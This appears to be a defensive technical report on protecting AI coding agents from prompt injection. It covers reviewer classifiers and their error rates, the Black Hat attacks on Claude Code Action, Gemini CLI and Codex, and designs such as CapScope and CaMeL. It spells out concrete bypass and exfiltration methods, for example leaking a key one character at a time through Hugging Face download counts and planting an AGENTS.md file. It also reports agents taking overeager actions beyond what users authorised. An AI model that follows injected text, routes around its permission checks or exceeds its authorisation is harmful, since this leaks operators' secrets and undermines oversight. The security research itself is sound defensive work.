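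The classifier can also lose information. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to publish code until the user lifts the ban. But it rereads the ban from the conversation each time it checks an action, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code replaces old messages with a summary. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

Helper agents need extra checks for a similar reason. When an agent gives part of a job to a helper, its instructions reach the helper as a user message, so anything they request appears to have the user's approval. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the agent hands it over, and reviews the helper's work when the helper returns it.

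OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, its tool calls and the relevant tool results. The reviewer does not see hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing facts with read-only checks. It could find the education officer's address on the museum page, but it would also read any instruction the attacker had planted there. Trębacz and colleagues report that attackers in their tests sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

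Auto-review also checks fewer actions. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files they can change and blocks network access, and sends the reviewer only requests to cross that boundary. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. After four of the refusals the agent finds a safer method, and after the other three it stops to ask the user.

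### Four false alarms in a thousand

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The table shows how often it made the wrong decision.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
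| Synthetic data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 85, and the full classifier about 4. Even the lower rate can disrupt long jobs, since an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false block if errors are independent (1 − 0.996^100). This is tolerable if the agent can try another way. At the same rate, a session would average 5,000 harmless actions before reaching 20 false blocks, but false blocks will be much more frequent if the classifier misunderstands a company's systems.

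The second stage reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. The 17% represents about 9 of 52 actions, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, when a user had said "Clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic could not reword the instructions to fix this without causing worse problems elsewhere.

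OpenAI's results for Auto-review are roughly similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. The two companies used different test cases, so the figures do not show which reviewer is better.

Consent was also the weak point in the first independent test of auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact scope was not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized. Over a third of the 253 changes were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. The agent sometimes made these edits because its usual command was unavailable.

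The classifier did little better on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so its decisions on these requests were no more useful than chance. Ji and colleagues made the cases deliberately ambiguous and tested the March system, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It does show that the classifier depends heavily on users saying exactly what they want.

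Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions at Anthropic's request. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether its code was public. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

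### No successes in 720 attempts

For the August announcement, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times and kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic. A successful injection would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of private data or a fraudulent payment.

| Model | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
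|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 42 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts against the Claude models succeeded, which is two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720. We therefore learn a lot from the test about how well the models resisted these attacks, but very little about what auto mode adds. Far more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review, and adding it cut that number by about 70%.

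The attack writers had also optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not revise them against the newer models or auto mode. This did not particularly disadvantage GPT-5.6 Sol, but it means the test doesn't show how the newer Claude models would do against adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues. Both products in the Trajectory Labs test were July versions, and OpenAI had released a new Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

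Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code directly while it was running Opus 5 in auto mode. When asked to summarise a web page, it ran his code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tried three versions five times each, so the percentages are rough. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

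The attack does not contradict the result of zero in 720. Willison (2026) relayed a reader's objection that it was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the page. Claude instead took a series of steps that each looked reasonable, in an environment the attacker had prepared. According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed, since it is a convenience that uses a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. Rehberger and Willison recommend running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

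### Running the command before approving it

A reviewer that reads only the conversation has trouble detecting harm in code that the agent did not write. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, auto mode's classifier can find the script in an earlier tool call. But the contents of a script that was already in the project reach the agent as a tool result, which Claude Code removes before the classifier's review.

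Wu and colleagues measured this weakness with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run an ordinary project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They ran Claude Code's auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of the tasks. With no approval step, the same agent caused harm in 71.6%, though in a different harness.

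Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Stricter review of the text could not tell the two apart. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewer the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

Their alternative, Caper, runs the command first. It saves a copy of the agent's container, a sealed-off working environment with no network access, then runs the command in the container and records which files it reads and changes. A reviewer then gets a short report of the effects. If the reviewer approves, the agent keeps the result. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, with the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

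A typical review took about three seconds. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, not a sent email, so it has to block the network while it tests a command. A malicious program could also detect the test and do nothing harmful until it ends, and Wu and colleagues did not try attacks designed to fool Caper. Their reviewer reads tool results as well as the report, so text from a web page can reach the reviewer again.

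## Code-review agents that leaked secrets through approved steps

Auto mode and Caper judge an agent's actions one at a time, but an agent can also cause harm through several actions that are each acceptable alone. In 2026, Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, showed this with agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own public code repositories.

Code-review agents review proposed code changes, called pull requests, and sort issues, which are mostly bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account can submit either to a public repository. When new text arrives, GitHub's automation service can start the agent on a temporary machine called a runner. No user is present to approve commands, so the harness approves them by fixed rules. The runner often holds secrets, such as the key to the model's paid service and a token that allows changes to the repository.

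Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the basic sequence. A stranger's pull request contains a tidy bug report that includes shell commands. The agent proposes the commands, the harness approves them because they look safe, and the agent posts the output on the public thread.

Reading a file changes nothing, so a rule that allows read-only commands correctly allows it. Posting results is also a sensible default, because the project's maintainers want to see what the agent found. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told Help Net Security. But if the file contains a secret, the two steps together publish it.

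### Three rounds against Claude Code

The most detailed account is *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on Meged's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. The attacks targeted Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code on GitHub, in the mode where someone mentions @claude and Anthropic's defaults determine which tools the agent can use. The stranger's text arrived in a GitHub issue.

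Those defaults let the agent edit files and run a few commands in Git, the program that stores a project's history. Anthropic had built 23 checks to catch tricks such as a second command hidden inside an approved one. However, one of the approved Git commands has an option for naming a program, which Git then runs. The checks treated this option as harmless text. This is the "two readers" fault from Joshi's catalogue, and it exposed every secret in the workflow to whoever wrote the issue.

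Anthropic responded by removing most shell access. Meged then found a list of over 40 read-only commands that Claude Code approved automatically, and a shorter list of commands that were restricted to reading files in the project folder. A command that prints a file backwards was on the long list but not the short one, so the agent could use it to read any file on the runner.

Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model because it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier. It said it would, however, be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then had the agent read a system file that exposes a running program's secrets, and a reporting feature published every tool result in the job's summary on GitHub. Anthropic closed that output channel, but the agent could still read the files.

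For the third round, Meged needed another way to get the secrets out. Claude Code's web-fetching tool normally requires permission before it contacts an unfamiliar site, but it exempted about 98 hosts so that agents could look up documentation. One of them was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often people have downloaded it.

Meged set up 64 model repositories, one for each character a secret could contain. The injected instructions told the agent to fetch a file from the repository that matched the secret's first character, which raised that repository's download count by one. Meged read the counts and repeated the process for the next character. Each fetch selects one of 64 repositories, so it conveys 6 bits. A 40-character key would take 40 fetches, none of which contacts a machine the attacker owns.

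According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Claude Code had approved all of Hugging Face's site, including pages that strangers control. The approval also bypassed any limits the operator had placed on the agent's tools. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

### A restriction that Gemini CLI did not enforce

Google's repository ran Gemini CLI on every new issue, in a mode that approves all tool calls. Operators could list the shell commands the agent was allowed to run, and Google recommended a strict list for this kind of job. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, explains that the harness ignored the details of the list in this mode. Even a strict list that permitted only one harmless shell command let the agent run any command.

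Google had also tried to keep secrets away from the agent. The harness ran the agent's commands in a child process, a separate running program, with the secrets removed from that process's settings. But the parent process still had them, and the operating system let the child read the parent's settings. According to the talk notes, a stranger with no privileges could use this to take the secrets and push code to a repository with over 100,000 stars, from which many people install software.

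GitHub's Copilot agent had the same weakness. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack by Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The agent read secrets from its parent process, encoded them to get past a scanner that looks for keys, and sent them through a network firewall in an ordinary code upload.

Google's advisory gives the Gemini CLI flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0, while the Hugging Face flaw scored 6.0. The scores use different versions of the scale, so they are only roughly comparable. Google's update enforces the command list in every mode. It also stops Gemini CLI from automatically trusting a project folder's settings when no user is present, because a stranger's pull request could include malicious settings.

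This second change broke existing workflows on purpose. Operators now have to set a variable that declares the folder trusted. If their workflow handles strangers' text, Google tells them to follow its security guidance and then set the same variable. The harness can check the variable, but not whether the operator followed the guidance.

### Instructions left for the next agent

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues used two Codex agents in turn. The first read the stranger's issue and classified it, without access to a GitHub token. Ordinary code checked the classification, and then the second agent, which had a token, applied the label. The design was careful, but both agents worked in the same folder.

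Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md as standing instructions at the start of every run. The talk notes describe the classifying agent as having no tools, but it could evidently write to the shared folder. A malicious issue could therefore lead it to write an AGENTS.md file and still return a valid classification. The code would accept the classification, and the labelling agent would load the attacker's instructions as the project's own.

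Codex's sandbox already protected some files that could affect later runs, such as scripts that Git runs automatically, but not AGENTS.md. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists the risk demonstrated in Codex as persistent prompt injection, whereas the attacks on Claude Code and Gemini CLI led to stolen credentials. OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files.

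### Whether the patches closed the problem

Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. Meged doesn't dispute that each of Anthropic's patches fixed its intended flaw, and says Anthropic paid fairly for the reports. But each patch also showed where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look for the next flaw. Meged argues that paying for one bypass at a time encourages a vendor to consider a problem closed while the underlying weakness remains, and prefers Google's decision to change its trust model.

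The file-reading flaw is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic didn't treat it as a security problem in itself, and Meged used it in two successive attacks that extracted data in different ways. Microsoft (2026) separately found that Claude Code Action could expose secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub text. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that the researcher RyotaK has found about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

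The patches may still have helped. Meged says the attacks became harder to detect each round, but they also became more laborious. Spelling out a key through download counts, for example, is much slower than running a program on the runner. Meged's employer does automated security testing, so it benefits if people see the problem as industry-wide. Still, the same kind of mistake in three independently built products is good evidence that it is common. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* cites Novee's count of over 100 public repositories with similar configurations.

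The published accounts don't give the number of attempts the injections needed. A low success rate would be less reassuring here than for a private assistant, because a stranger can keep opening issues. If each issue had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who opened 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), unless a maintainer noticed and blocked the account.

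### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Claude Code Action met all three because it had keys on the runner, read issues written by strangers, and could publish a summary or fetch a web page.

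Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October of that year, extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three, Meta says the agent should be supervised, through human approval or some other reliable check. The table shows how the rule applies to the agents Meged attacked.

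| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | issues | keys on the runner | summaries, web requests |
| Gemini CLI | issues | keys in the parent process | shell commands, code uploads |
| Codex, classifying | issues | no GitHub token | files in the shared folder |
| Codex, labelling | none intended | GitHub token | labels |

Claude Code Action and Gemini CLI break the rule. Each Codex agent seems to follow it, since the classifying agent has no token and the labelling agent isn't supposed to read strangers' instructions. But AGENTS.md carries a stranger's text from one to the other, so the labelling agent has all three properties. Applying the rule correctly requires treating agents that share a folder as a single session.

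Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. An agent with this combination, such as the classifying agent, can do damage even without access to private data. Meta changed the wording to "lower risk".

### What removing one condition costs

Suppose the museum from the earlier examples keeps its website's code in a public repository, where an agent sorts visitors' bug reports, reviews proposed changes and fixes small errors.

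If the agent reads only what staff write, it can keep its keys and its ability to change the code. But it can no longer sort visitors' reports, which may be the main reason for having it. Visitors' text can also still get through the filter, because when a staff member pastes a visitor's complaint into a new issue, GitHub records the staff member as the author.

Taking away the agent's keys limits it less. It can still read the public code and write a review, but someone else has to apply labels and upload fixes. In a private repository, the code itself is sensitive, so the agent would still have access to sensitive information without the keys.

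The museum could instead block every channel the agent could use to send data out, so that it can only write a report for staff. The agent then couldn't reply to visitors, download a library to run the tests or look up current documentation. A staff member would also have to act on every report.

Requiring human approval would preserve all these abilities, but staff would have to approve actions throughout the day. In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands. Few people would notice that a request for a file on Hugging Face conveyed one character of a key.

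### Dropping to the stranger's privileges

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, quotes a rule that is more specific about which powers to remove. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. A stranger on GitHub can read the museum's public code and comment on an issue, but can't apply labels, upload code to the repository or read its secrets. So after reading a stranger's issue, the agent should only be able to read the code and comment.

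To apply the rule, the harness can look up the author's permissions on GitHub. If a thread has several authors, the agent should keep only the permissions that all of them have. The agent would then no longer be a confused deputy, because it could do for a stranger only what the stranger could already do alone.

The agent's permissions have to drop before it can use what it already holds. If it reads a key and then opens the issue, removing its access to the key is too late, because the key is already in its context and it can still post it in a comment. The restriction must also apply to the agent's output, so an AGENTS.md file written after reading a stranger's issue would have only a stranger's authority. To enforce this, the harness would need to track the origin of each file as well as who wrote the original issue.

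### Secrets, network access and separate jobs

The most direct protection is to keep secrets off any machine where the agent can run commands. The Gemini CLI and Copilot attacks show that removing secrets from the agent's own process isn't enough. A separate service can hold the model key and add it to each request after the request leaves the runner. An attacker could still run up a bill by making the agent send requests, but could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

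Some jobs need a token with write access to the repository. The operator can limit that token to one kind of change and have it expire when the job ends. According to Techzine, GitHub's March roadmap includes secrets with a narrower scope and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

Network limits are useful, but they can easily allow too much. Claude Code's list of approved hosts was based on where the agent could safely read, but the leak depended on what strangers could observe about its requests. The operator could block Hugging Face and give the agent a pre-downloaded copy of the documentation, so that reading a page never sends an outside request. A firewall also has to cover approved services, since the Copilot agent uploaded code to GitHub, which the firewall had to allow for the agent to do its job.

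Separating reading and publishing into two jobs lets the agent stay more useful. For the museum's bug reports, a reading job without secrets could choose one of eight labels. A publishing job written in ordinary code would check that the label is on the list and apply it with a token that can only apply labels. The worst a malicious report could do through this channel is get the wrong label. The two jobs must not share a folder, and the publishing job should accept only the label.

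A code review has to be free text, so a fixed list won't work. But if the reading job never has access to anything private, the publishing job can post the review without leaking a secret. The attacker can still influence the review, for example by getting the agent to praise a harmful change, so a maintainer should not accept a stranger's code based on the agent's review alone.

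## Keeping permissions outside the context: CapScope and CaMeL

The museum's separate reading and publishing jobs are safe because a person decided in advance what each could do. A general assistant gets a different request every time, so nobody can set its permissions by hand. Two research systems, CapScope and CaMeL, automatically work out the permissions for each request.

CapScope and CaMeL both set the agent's limits before it reads anything an outsider could have written. They derive these limits from trusted input, mainly the user's request, and ordinary code stores them outside the model's context. Text in the context, such as a web page, can still change what the model asks for, but it can't change the stored limits, so the harness can enforce them without recognising malicious text.

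Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the principle behind such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In their simplest pattern, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot, for example, could choose between links to the customer's last order and to the password settings. CapScope and CaMeL let agents do much more varied work.

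### An effect and a scope

Many coding agents have what security engineers call ambient authority, which means that an agent that can name a file can also edit it. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, replace this with a list of capabilities for each agent. In CapScope, a capability is a pair:

Cap[e, φ]

Here e is an effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a scope, a test of a call's arguments. A capability covers a call if the tool has that effect and the arguments pass the test. For example, a capability to write inside the folder `src/` covers an edit to `src/fees.py`, but not a shell command or an edit to a file in another folder.

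The tests catch some familiar tricks. CapScope works out where a path leads before comparing it with the permitted folder, so `src/../.env` counts as a file outside `src/`. It also splits compound commands and checks every part, so permission to run pytest, a program that runs a Python project's tests, does not extend to a second command typed after it.

### Mint, derive, invoke

CapScope has one rule for creating permissions, one for passing them on and one for using them.

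Minting creates the capabilities before the agent opens any file. A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the whole job will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into capabilities and fixes them as the upper limit on what the agent may do during the task. An attacker who can name a file could still use the name to pass text to this model, a risk that Bouras and colleagues did not test.

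Deriving capabilities narrows them. When the main agent, called the orchestrator, gives part of the job to a helper, it proposes the helper's capabilities. The harness installs those that fit under the ceiling and drops the rest. For example, permission to write in `src/` can shrink to a single file but can't grow to cover the whole project.

When an agent invokes a tool, the harness checks that agent's list for a capability that covers the call before running it. If there is none, the harness blocks the call and notifies the model. If the job needs something outside the ceiling, the harness can ask the user for approval, which the model cannot give itself. An approval counts as minting a new capability.

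The agent must also be unable to change the lists with its tools. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses harnesses that withdraw permissions when an agent first reads untrusted text. In one case, withdrawing approval for a command did not help, because the agent could still restore the approval by editing the settings. The harness also had to withdraw write access to the settings.

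### A false notice about a signing key

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example in which a user asks for help fixing a login module's failing tests. The ceiling allows the agents to read the project, write in `src/`, and run pytest and a type checker. The orchestrator sends one helper, the runner, to run the tests, and will later send another, the patcher, to edit the code. The runner can read the `tests/` folder and run pytest, but it has no capability to write anything.

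Someone has planted code in the tests that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a request to put a new one in `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker made the new key, so they can forge login tokens if it reaches the product.

Under CapScope, the runner may follow the notice and try to replace the key, but the harness blocks the call because the runner doesn't have permission to write. A list of forbidden actions would miss the call, because the notice contains no dangerous command and the file is ordinary source code. A single policy for the whole task would also allow it, since the repair itself requires writing in `src/`.

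The runner can still mention the notice in its report. If the orchestrator also believes the notice and asks the patcher to change the key, the patcher may well have permission to do so. The harness can stop the change only if the patcher's scope excludes the key file.

### 300 repair runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put an injection in the README, the AGENTS.md file of standing instructions, a skill file (a reusable prompt), a comment in the source code, or the test output. The injections were requests for ordinary-looking actions that weren't needed to fix the bug, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Every run used the same model, qwen3.5-flash, and the same division of work between an orchestrator and its helpers.

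With four sets of permissions and three trials of each combination, this made 300 runs, or 75 for each set.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

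The fixed list made almost no difference. The most informative comparison is between CapScope and the task policy, because both were based on the user's request before any agent read an injection. CapScope mainly added separate permissions for each helper, and the number of successful attacks fell from 33 to 3.

The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness blocked every attempt in 31 of those 34.

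All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. The orchestrator usually reads that file, and it also writes the helpers' assignments and proposes their capabilities. The check on each call is exact, but a model helped write the list of capabilities it enforces. Bouras and colleagues explain that the remaining attacks succeed when a helper gets more capabilities than its job requires, or when the injected text influences which ones it gets.

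Two of the seven incomplete repairs failed because the ceiling left out a permission the repair needed. In two others, the runner found the right fix, but the orchestrator did not pass it to a helper that could write. The other three hit the time limit, although their tests were passing at the end. The mean time was more than twice as long as with no restrictions, partly because the model often repeated a blocked request. The median time was 208 seconds.

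These were small repairs by one model, and Bouras and colleagues did not adapt their injections to CapScope. An attacker who knew the design would probably target the orchestrator and the permissions it grants.

### Two models and a placeholder

CapScope lets an agent read outside text and then limits what the agent can do. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. This idea comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

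In that pattern, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads text from outside sources. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. If the user wants a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it and ordinary software stores it under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can use that name to have the software display the summary without seeing its text.

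This stops an email from adding a tool call, but the email can still change the details of a call the user wanted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the CaMeL paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, gives an example that Willison (2025) relays in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then sends the document there.

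### Reminding Bob about a meeting

CaMeL adds a record of where every value came from. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it. The answer must have the form of an email address.
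3. Send the reminder to that address.

The privileged model writes this program before anything fetches the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the steps and tags each value with its source.

| Value | Source | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| subject and text of the reminder | privileged model, from the user's request | yes |
| latest email | inbox | no |
| Bob's address | quarantined model, from the latest email | no |

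CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data, whereas a CapScope capability permits an action. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In Willison's example, the assistant can always fetch email, but it needs the user's approval to send a message unless the recipient's address is known and trusted.

Suppose the email contains a hidden line giving the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may return that address, which has the right form. But the interpreter has recorded that it came from the email and doesn't find it among the trusted addresses, so it prompts the user before sending the reminder. If the hidden line also includes a request for a copy of the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step for that.

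Unlike auto mode's classifier, CaMeL's interpreter could trace the education officer's address to the museum page, so a dialog could at least show the user where the address came from.

This kind of tracking should err on the side of caution. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a CaMeL-style email program in a formal language. Its labels may mark a harmless value as untrusted, but they don't mark a value as trusted if it came from untrusted text.

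### CaMeL's results and their limits

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the CaMeL paper's results with OpenAI's o3 model. Under attack, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

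The attacks came from a fixed set, and spotlighting and StruQ also once looked strong against fixed sets of attacks. CaMeL's finished programs should be harder to attack, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody has run a standard, independent adaptive test on CaMeL and similar systems.

They ran an initial test on Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes and can loosen during a task. Their adaptive attack tried to persuade that model that the malicious action was already authorised. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent, perhaps because its milder wording also had less effect on the agent. The agent was a small model, and Progent cut the share of tasks it completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. These results are weak evidence about what a skilled attacker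 could do.

### Damage within the rules

Neither system prevents an attacker from misusing a permission the agent properly has. In CapScope, a patcher that reads a poisoned comment could put a back door in the file it is meant to repair. In CaMeL, the attacker has to act through values in the program. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. An injection in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the schedule.

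An answer to the user can also be wrong. If the museum page gives a false ticket price, the quarantined model will put it in the summary, and no rule about tool calls applies. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm. Limiting what the quarantined model can return helps, as with the museum's fixed list of labels for bug reports. For example, the model could be limited to answering yes or no on whether a file is an invoice.

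An attacker can also exploit the branches in a program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their programs include branches for obstacles such as cookie banners. An advertisement can imitate a cookie banner, so that the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. The program already contained the click, and the attacker only had to trigger it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy about recipients or files has no equivalent here, because the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do.

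A program's choices can also leak information. Suppose a program opens one web page if a private note mentions redundancies and a different page if the note does not. The note's words never leave the system, and both web addresses came from the trusted planner, but whoever runs the pages can see which one the program opened. The attack that spelled out a key through Hugging Face download counts used the same principle. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system, one of them through errors that an attacker can trigger.

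Both designs also depend on their inputs being labeled correctly. If a user pastes a paragraph from a malicious page into the request, the system treats it as the user's own words.

### When the plan depends on the page

A program written in advance suits a request to pay a particular bill, because the agent's steps are already known (read the bill, then send the money). It doesn't suit a request to do whatever the latest email asks, because the steps depend on what the email says.

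In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes. For example, the agent may need to follow an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of the tasks. Without a defence, three of the models completed between 52% and 60%, and the fourth completed 10%.

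Li and colleagues built every task to need replanning, so the score of zero shows that the limit is real but not how often users would run into it. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out one way of getting past an unexpected step. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of planning. An agent that failed all six would lose about 6 percentage points, so AgentDojo can make a fixed plan seem to barely limit what an agent can do.

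The planner can prepare for more situations, but its programs become longer and branch more. Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of a program's steps were fallbacks that a typical run never used. Even so, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

CapScope should handle unexpected results better than CaMeL because it fixes the permissions but not the steps. Its agents can read an error message and try something else, as long as the permissions allow the new action. The drawback is that the models choosing the actions have read whatever the attacker wrote.

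### Code that runs inside a permitted command

The planted test code could replace the signing key directly instead of printing a notice. Pytest runs the project's own code, and the harness checks only the pytest command, which the runner is allowed to use. The key would change even though no model had followed an injected instruction or requested a write. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that CapScope still needs a sandbox.

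A sandbox works at the operating-system level, so its limits apply to every program a command starts. For the runner, it could make `src/` read-only and block the network. Keeping secrets also requires a sandbox, because CapScope limits which files an agent can open with the reading tool, but search commands such as `grep` can still search other files. CaMeL would have a similar gap if one of its tools ran shell commands, because the interpreter can check a command's input and output but not what the command does while it runs.

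A sandbox alone would not have stopped the false notice. If all the agents share one sandbox in which `src/` is writable, the runner can change the key as easily as the patcher can. A sandbox that lets an agent send email also cannot distinguish Bob's address from an attacker's. Capabilities and provenance tags handle these cases, while the sandbox covers whatever happens inside a permitted program.

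### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL.

They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One helper read the applicants' database, which contained an injected request to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's program then put the summary into its message to a second helper, which sends notifications. That helper treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the injected request as part of a trusted instruction and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the data to the outside address.

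The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for sending each other instructions and data. The receiving privileged model reads the instructions but can use the data only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool result.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These rates are averages over five models, each tested on 949 cases. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the fixed attacks were not a hard test for the newest models.

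On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a complete program without seeing the data, so the losses from CaMeL may keep shrinking.

### Checks on whole programs and whole runs

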